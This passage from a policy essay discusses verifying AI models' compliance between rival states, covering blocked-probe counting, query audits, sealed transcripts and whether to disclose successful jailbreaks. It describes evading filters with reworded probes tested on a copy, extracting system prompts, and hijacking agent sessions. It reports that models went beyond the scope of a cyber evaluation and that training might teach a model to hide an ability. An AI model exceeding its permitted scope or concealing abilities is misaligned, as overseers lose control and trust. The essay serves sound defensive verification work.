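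The verdict therefore depends heavily on how the agreement counts blocked probes. If they count as refusals, State B gains from a strict filter, because every blocked probe improves its score. If they count as failures, State A can fail any model by sending probes it knows the filter will block. Leaving blocked probes out of the total has nearly the same effect as counting them as refusals, since neither method counts the nine failures.

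It would be more accurate to treat the result of a blocked probe as unknown. Let $F$ be the number of failures that State A observes, $B$ the number of blocked probes and $L$ the number of failures that the agreement tolerates. The true number of failures then lies between $F$ and $F + B$, so

- the model fails if $F > L$,
- it passes if $F + B \leq L$,
- and the result is otherwise inconclusive.

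In the example, $F$ is 0, $B$ is 135 and $L$ is 5, so the session is inconclusive. This rule avoids unsupported verdicts, but State A can still prevent any model from passing by sending overreaching probes until $B$ is large enough.

The states can avoid this problem by letting the model answer the blocked probes inside the enclave. The grader would score those answers for compliance with the agreement, and nobody outside would see them. Answers about codes or system prompts wouldn't affect the score, since the grading rule would cover only power grids. All nine failures would then count. If the testers work outside the enclave and read the other answers themselves, the enclave could run and grade a random sample of the blocked probes. A sample of 30 of the 135 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the nine failures.

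### What should use up the budget?

A limit of 2,000 probes prevents slower overreach, such as checking a long list of documents for membership in the training data, but not faster overreach, such as extracting the system prompt.

The budget should also limit the length of each probe, since State A could otherwise put a hundred questions into one. If State A pads every probe to 1,000 tokens before encrypting it, State B can enforce the limit without learning how long the real text is. Each attempt after a rollback should count as another probe, because the model gives a new answer each time.

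It is less clear whether a blocked probe should count against the budget. If blocked probes don't count and the filter's rules are secret, State A can send any number of them to work out what the filter blocks. But if State A helped write the filter, it can run its own copy and learn the same thing without sending any probes. Counting blocked probes then does little except penalise State A for the filter's mistakes.

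A copy of the filter also makes overreach easier, because State A could test reworded probes on the copy and use its query budget only on those it knows will get through. Nayan and colleagues argue that an attacker who rewords every query to avoid detection needs more queries and so progresses more slowly, which is true when the attacker has to test each rewording on the live system. The filter would probably catch far fewer than 90 per cent of overreaching probes from an attacker model trained against the copy.

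### Why a refusal can reveal the answer

An answer filter can leak a secret by refusing to reveal it. Researchers first studied this problem in databases. Suppose a database holds three secret numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Users may ask for the largest number in any group, and a program called an auditor refuses to answer if the answer would let them work out any one of the numbers. A user asks for the largest of all three, learns that it is 9, and then asks for the largest of $a$ and $b$.

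- If $a$ or $b$ is 9, the answer is 9. This doesn't show which of them it is, so the auditor answers.
- If both are below 9, the answer would show that $c$ is 9, so the auditor refuses.

A user who knows the auditor's rule can therefore conclude from a refusal that $c$ is 9.

A refusal can also reveal more when combined with a later answer. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three numbers between 0 and 100, where users must not learn any of them to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor refuses. The user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100, since any other sum would have been safe to give. Next, the user asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and learns that it is 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.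 The auditor's mistake was to check the second question against earlier answers but not against the earlier refusal.

State B's model could leak in the same way. Suppose State A asks it for a decoder for control equipment, and the answer filter withholds any program that works. State A receives the program only if it is useless, so it learns from a refusal that the model has the skill the filter was supposed to hide.

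Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy. The auditor must decide whether to refuse using only what the user already knows, which is the new question and the earlier questions and answers. In symbols, the decision about question $t$ is

$$D_t = f(q_1, \dots, q_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $q_i$ are the questions and $a_i$ the answers, with a refusal recorded in place of an answer. The answer to the new question, $a_t$, is not among the inputs. A user who knows the rule $f$ can predict every refusal, so the refusal adds no information about the secret $S$. If $H_t$ stands for everything inside the brackets, then $I(D_t; S \mid H_t) = 0$.

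The auditor has to refuse much more often under the new rule, because it must refuse whenever *any* set of numbers that fits the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. Once the user knows that the largest of the three numbers is 9, $c$ could be 9 and the others smaller, so the auditor has to refuse the question about $a$ and $b$ every time. If each number is equally likely to be the only 9, the auditor could have answered safely two times out of three under the old rule.

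Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an auditor can handle questions about maximum values in this way. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later described a method for several types of question, including sums, maxima and minima. A language model is much harder to audit than a list of numbers, because nobody can work through every model that would have given the same earlier answers.

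The two states could use a cruder version of the rule, in which the filter decides by subject before the model answers. It would block every request for a decoder, whether or not the model could write one. A refusal would reveal nothing about the model's skill, but State A would lose some legitimate probes about control equipment. State A could also predict the filter's decisions exactly, which would make the filter easier to evade.

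AdvGuard's refusals are safe in this sense because they depend only on the queries. Nayan and colleagues tested a simpler defence that suppresses answers that overlap with the system prompt, but a suppressed answer confirms the overlap. They also tested PromptKeeper, which detects a leaking answer and has the model write a new one using a dummy system prompt, so the user sees an ordinary answer instead of a refusal. PromptKeeper reduced leaks of the whole prompt to 3 per cent or less. For a verifier, however, a replaced answer is worse than a refusal, because State A would unknowingly be grading text that the model didn't produce under its real instructions.

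If the attacker model works inside the enclave, refusals reach it but not State A's staff, so they can leak information only through the final report. The grader should also read each answer before the answer filter changes it, because the filter could remove the lines that prove a violation.

### How much should the report contain?

A fixed report might give the model's identification number, the verdict, and how many probes the model answered, how many it failed and how many the filter blocked. With 2,000 probes, the verdict and the three counts together take fewer than 35 bits. In Cankaya's draft design, the evaluation environment similarly outputs only a disclosure in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

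A short report can still reveal individual answers. Shmatikov points out that a total of yes-or-no values gives away every one of them if they are all "yes". If the report has a line for each subject, and the model complied with all 50 probes about decoding protocols, State A knows the result of each one. Overlapping totals are also risky. In another of his examples, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, and a user learns three totals:

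$$x + y + w = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1.$$

The only solution is that $w$ and $z$ are 1 and the others are 0. If the values could be any real numbers, many solutions would fit the same totals. The report should therefore use a few broad categories that don't overlap.

The report must also be released in the same form whatever it contains. If a program could withhold a report that revealed too much, a missing report would reveal as much as a refusal.

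Shmatikov mentions random noise as an alternative to refusing questions. Here the noise would protect State B's answers from State A, whereas the noise added to scores earlier protected State A's hidden test from State B. Tlaie and Farrell list differential privacy, the standard method for choosing the amount of noise, as a possible safeguard. With parameter $\varepsilon$, it ensures that changing one answer multiplies the probability of any particular report by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a count, the program can achieve this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with scale $1/\varepsilon$.

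Suppose the agreement allows 40 failures and the model has 50. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a scale of 10, and the model has an 18 per cent chance of passing anyway. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that chance falls to about 2 in 100,000, but one answer can then change the probability of a report by a factor of 2.7.

Noise does little to protect the secrets State B cares about most. It can hide whether the model complied with one probe, but a general skill affects many answers. If a skill changes 300 answers, the limit at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ becomes $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, which is no protection. Whoever chooses the noise can also shift the result, so both states would have to supply secret random numbers for the enclave to combine. The enclave would then have to store the noisy result and repeat it if asked again, because State A could average out fresh noise over many requests.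 For most purposes, a few broad categories seem better, because they leave the count of failures exact.

### Transcripts that open only in a dispute

State A needs more than a short report when State B contests the verdict. If the report gives 60 failures and State B blames the grader, State A has no evidence to show anyone. Releasing the whole transcript would settle the dispute but expose both sides' secrets. The states could instead seal the transcript and open small parts of it when they disagree.

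Cankaya's design works on this principle. The verifier receives only signed hashes of the records, while the developer stores the records in plain text. The verifier can later demand that the developer put a random selection of the records into the secure evaluation environment.

Adaptive probing needs a different storage arrangement, because State B must not keep a readable record of State A's attacks. The procedure could run as follows.

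1. The enclave adds a long random number to each exchange, computes a hash of the two together and gives both states a signed list of the hashes. Without the random number, State B could guess likely probes, hash them and look for matches.
2. The enclave encrypts the transcript and splits the key into three parts, for State A, State B and a neutral third party. Any two parts are enough to open it, so State B can't block a dispute by withholding its part.
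3. The encrypted transcript stays in the room that both states guard, so that State A and the third party can't open it secretly.
4. If a state disputes the verdict, a random draw selects the exchanges to open. Neither state can then use the dispute to look for something else, or choose only the exchanges that support its case.
5. After a fixed period without a dispute, the states destroy the transcript.

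The selection can be small when the dispute is about a fail. Suppose the grader reported 60 failures and the agreement allows 40. State B's complaint would change the result only if at least 20 of the 60 are mistakes. If exactly 20 were mistakes, ten exchanges drawn at random would all be real failures only about 1 per cent of the time. So if a neutral reader opens ten at random and confirms them all, State B's complaint is very probably wrong. The reader would have to understand power grids well enough to judge the answers, and some of the probes may contain classified material. State A might prefer a reader from a country with which it already shares such material, but State B would have to accept that country too.

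If the reader finds mistakes, the states may need to disclose more. Cankaya says they should agree in advance on successive levels of disclosure, ending in a finding of technical error or bad faith. The next level might be another 20 exchanges, followed by a full regrading inside the enclave by a program that both states have approved. Cankaya's design is still a working draft, and he invites suggestions for a procedure that would satisfy both parties.

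Disputing a pass requires opening far more of the transcript than disputing a fail. Suppose the grader reported no failures, but State A suspects that it missed 41, one more than the agreement allows. Those 41 would be spread over 2,000 exchanges, so a reader would have to open about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, and one missed failure wouldn't prove that there were 40 others. Opening that many exchanges would expose more of State B's secrets and more of State A's attacks. State A should therefore test the grader thoroughly before the session.

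## Should the verifier tell the developer which attacks worked?

Suppose State A's session ends in a fail because the model complied with 60 of the 2,000 probes and the agreement tolerates only 40. State A could send State B the 60 probes that worked, describe the weakness in general terms, or report only the fail. Enclaves and filters don't determine which option to choose, because State A decides what to reveal.

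### Reasons to tell

State B can't easily fix a fault it can't find. If the public can use the model, criminals may find the same attacks first. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers should be able to report any jailbreak to the developer quickly, and that the developer should fix it urgently. One of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many requests, in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public.

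State A loses little by disclosing an attack of this kind, because criminals can put it together too, and disclosure may prevent real harm. But disclosure helps less if the model has many such weaknesses. If it has 200 and State A reveals six, 194 will remain after the developer fixes those six.

State B may also need to see the attacks to contest the verdict. A grader can mistake textbook facts for dangerous help, and a mistaken failing verdict could have serious consequences. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyber tasks.

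The developer's knowledge of its own model could improve the test. In 2023, Anthropic said it could have helped its auditors, the evaluation group ARC (now METR), if it had known more about their method.

This supports telling the developer about the method before or during a test, which reveals much more than listing the successful attacks afterwards. It is also one company's guess about what its help would have added, since nobody repeated the audit with that help. The deeper access that Bucknall and colleagues prefer could bring many of the same benefits and keep evaluators independent, though the evaluators would spend some time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

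Between rival states, giving the verifier deeper access instead shifts the risk of exposing secrets from State A, the verifier, to State B, the developer. Deeper access might mean a version of the model without safeguards, which State B would probably guard more closely than State A guards its probes.

### Reasons not to tell

Once State A discloses an attack, it can no longer surprise State B with that attack. State B can patch against it, and one example may be enough to do so, as in the *Rapid Response* experiments.

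Suppose State A has 20 attack strategies, and the 60 successful probes came from six of them. If it discloses six strategies after every session, it will have two left after the third. Developing more takes skilled people and money, so a poorly funded verifier has to limit how many it discloses. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts the budget of the US government's testing centre at $10 million a year. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts it at $15 million, and the British institute's at nearly $90 million.

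### What institutes and companies do now

The two government bodies with the best-documented practice tell companies a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute says its safeguards work is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. A tester that wants to help developers in this way has to tell them what it finds.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the British institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI then found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI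 deployed fixes within one business day.

AISI tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in repeated rounds. It had access to versions without the usual refusals and could read the misuse monitor's reasoning. It reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities to OpenAI, which changed its products, policy enforcement and filter training in response.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar help. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters.

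NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also reports concrete security improvements at both companies, but it refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. So most of the evidence that disclosure worked comes from the companies that received the findings.

The case for full disclosure depends on the kind of fault. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with a trick that hijacks the model, and fixing one of those flaws can break the whole attack. OpenAI repaired the flaws in a day, which it could hardly have done without knowing where they were, and that is a strong argument for disclosing such flaws in full. Retraining a filter on reported jailbreaks is less reliable, because the filter may learn to block only those examples. AISI's repeated rounds of testing partly address this, because testers can try new attacks against the latest fix.

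Testers sometimes have to report more than successful attacks. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation, which had begun on 25 July in controlled networks built to resemble real ones. OpenAI has since called for clearer procedures for reporting such incidents. Even a verifier that normally discloses nothing should warn the developer if the model starts attacking computers outside the test, so an agreement between states would need an exception for such warnings.

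A verifier can tell a developer which attacks worked without telling the public. The American centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It could still share its findings with companies privately.

### What the developer may keep

If State B hosts the model, it has all the probes, regardless of what State A discloses, unless something stops it from keeping them. Some companies promise certain customers "zero data retention", meaning they store no prompts or answers. Bucknall and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify this, and found it unclear whether companies offer it for outside evaluations. They suggest that cryptography might one day make it possible to prove that an interface isn't logging its traffic, but they knew of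 no work on this.

Copying a probe leaves no trace on State A's side. State A could put invented phrases into some of its probes and later check whether State B's next model completes them. This might catch a developer that carelessly trained on the raw text, but not one whose staff read the probes or trained on reworded versions. A promise not to *store* the probes doesn't rule out a program that reads each one as it arrives. An attested enclave is more convincing than a promise, because State A can check the software inside it.

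The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than a retention promise by restricting how companies use outside evaluators' results. Under its measure on monitoring models after release, signatories agree to access, store and analyse these results only to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. They also agree not to train on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

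This rule lets a company keep the probes but restricts what it may do with them. It forbids the easiest kind of narrow patching, but staff who had studied the probes to reduce a risk could write similar ones, and it is debatable whether training on those would break the rule. A company that signed the Code can at least expect questions from the European Commission, whereas no such authority oversees State B.

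The Code is vaguer about what evaluators should receive. It calls for "appropriate" access, information and time without defining them, as Charnock and colleagues point out. In January 2026 they proposed three levels of access, from questioning the model with minimal information about it to full access to its internals. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to assess the property under test.

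Giving evaluators better access can also expose more of their methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting companies' secrets with audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there. On State B's server, such a trail would be a detailed record of State A's methods. The two states could keep the trail inside the enclave, sealed with the transcript.

### Four policies compared

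The table compares four policies for the session with 60 failures. "Sealed exchanges" are those in the encrypted transcript.

| Policy | What State B can fix | What State A loses | How the states settle a disputed fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of the successful attacks | The six strategies and their close variants | Six of its 20 strategies, and examples of what its grader counts as a failure | State B checks all 60, and a neutral reader rules on those it contests |
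| The weakness without the attack | The weakness, if State B can find its own way to trigger it | A hint about its interests and methods | A neutral reader opens a random sample of sealed exchanges |
| Disclosure once replacements exist | Little at first, then the same as under full disclosure | The cost of developing replacements, and the old attacks when it releases them | A neutral reader at first, and State B's own check later |
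| Verdict only | Whatever its own testing turns up | Almost nothing | A neutral reader or a second session |

Under **full disclosure**, State A can still withhold the 1,940 failed probes, which contain most of the evidence of how its attacker model searches. It should also send the 60 successful exchanges in random order so that their sequence reveals nothing. State B can then read the case against it, and to rebut it needs to show that 20 of the 60 are mistakes.

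**Disclosing only the weakness** can leak more information the more precisely State A describes it. State A might report that the model reveals too much about substation equipment in long conversations. If the report names one of eight subjects and one of four styles of conversation, it has 32 possible values and so carries at most 5 bits. State B would then have to search for the fault with its own attacker model. A capable developer could do this and might also find related faults, but a less capable one might find nothing and conclude that the verdict was wrong.

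State B could also take the shortcut of training the model to refuse every question about substations. The next test should therefore include harmless questions on the same subject to check whether the model still answers them.

**Delayed disclosure** tries to get the fault fixed without leaving State A short of attacks. It could work like this.

1. At the end of the session, State A adds a long random number to each successful attack and gives State B a signed hash of the two together. This commits State A to the attack without revealing it.
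2. State A develops a new attack. To check that it differs enough from the old one, it trains a public model to resist the old attack and confirms that the new one still works on that model.
3. State A releases the old attack and its random number. State B computes the hash and confirms that it matches.
4. When an agreed deadline passes, State A releases the attack even if it has no replacement.

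The deadline matters. If State A holds one session a year and can develop only two new strategies in that time, State B would wait three years to learn about the last of the six. By then, State B would probably have replaced the model. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the attack could use it.

The waiting period does let State A notice if an undisclosed attack suddenly stops working, which would mean that either State B has made the model more robust or the attack has leaked. State A can then try other undisclosed attacks to find out which.

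**Reporting only the verdict** protects State A best, but State B learns only that something is wrong, not where to look. A second session, for which State B would have to supply another 2,000 answers, can settle whether the first fail was bad luck. If the model's true failure rate were 3 per cent and the probes were independent, a repeat would produce 40 or fewer failures only about once in 280 attempts. But if the grader was faulty, repeating the session with it would probably give the same faulty result, so State B would still need someone to read a sample of the exchanges.

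None of the four options suits every test. If State B claims that a public model refuses dangerous requests, State A has a good reason to want the faults fixed. It could immediately disclose attacks built from public techniques, describe the other weaknesses in general terms, and release the remaining attacks by a deadline. If State B claims that a model *can't* plan an attack on a power grid, "verdict only" is safer, because training on the successful probes could teach the model to hide the ability. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest varying how much the public is told, with less transparency for evaluations that rely on national security information.

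The states should choose the disclosure policy before the session. If State A could choose afterwards, its silence about a particular attack would show State B that the attack was valuable. State A could also disclose minor faults to keep State B busy while saving the serious ones for its own use.

### When the two sides are rivals

The United States and China have no arrangement under which any of these policies would apply. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that neither includes verification or enforcement, and classifies both as voluntary confidence-building measures.

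A group of Chinese and Western researchers published a more ambitious agenda on 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how to turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that an outsider can check. They regard three approaches to checking these claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary.

Specific, measurable claims would make disclosure easier to negotiate. The two sides could argue endlessly about what counts as evidence for or against "State B's model is safe." If the claim is instead "State B's model complies with at most 40 of 2,000 requests for help attacking power grids," both sides know what State A must prove to justify a fail, and State A may need to reveal only a few exchanges to prove it. The narrower claim also gives State A less room to collect evidence on other subjects.

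Shih and colleagues also discuss how to make research on verification methods trustworthy to both countries. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of joint research between rivals.

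States A and B could rehearse their whole procedure on a public model. They could build the grader, the enclave software and the rules for disputes together, since both need to trust them. State A would have to develop its attacks alone, because State B would know how to resist any attack it had helped to design. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes research on managing AI's risks as often in the interest of competing countries, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property.

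This is still a research agenda. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more testing and more work with public authorities and companies.

Much of what AISI and CAISI do wouldn't work between rivals in the meantime. They can give OpenAI a working attack because they expect OpenAI to fix the fault, not reuse the attack against them. OpenAI can give AISI a version of its model without refusals because it doesn't expect AISI to build a competing model. The agreements are voluntary, so each side can leave if the other abuses its trust. Even companies in the same country can find such terms hard to settle. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

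The verifier also needs a recipient who can keep a disclosure secret and order a repair. Lee and Hedlin observe that China has no specialised central body like CAISSI, and that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. In the United States, no federal law specifically requires companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. If each side sent its findings directly to the other's companies, the governments might never learn whether anyone had fixed the faults.

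The verifier's independence also matters more between rivals. Officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics at home worry that the government might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A rival would worry instead that the government might order a fail for political reasons, so it would have more cause to reject a verdict that came without evidence.

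Chinese writers also want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that the developer need not be the only holder of a model's records, and that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the weights or data. Dong also favours replicable tests, which are harder to combine with secret attacks because a second tester needs the probes to replicate an adaptive session exactly. The two states could let a neutral tester rerun the sealed transcript inside the enclave, which would confirm what the model answered without giving the attacks to State B.
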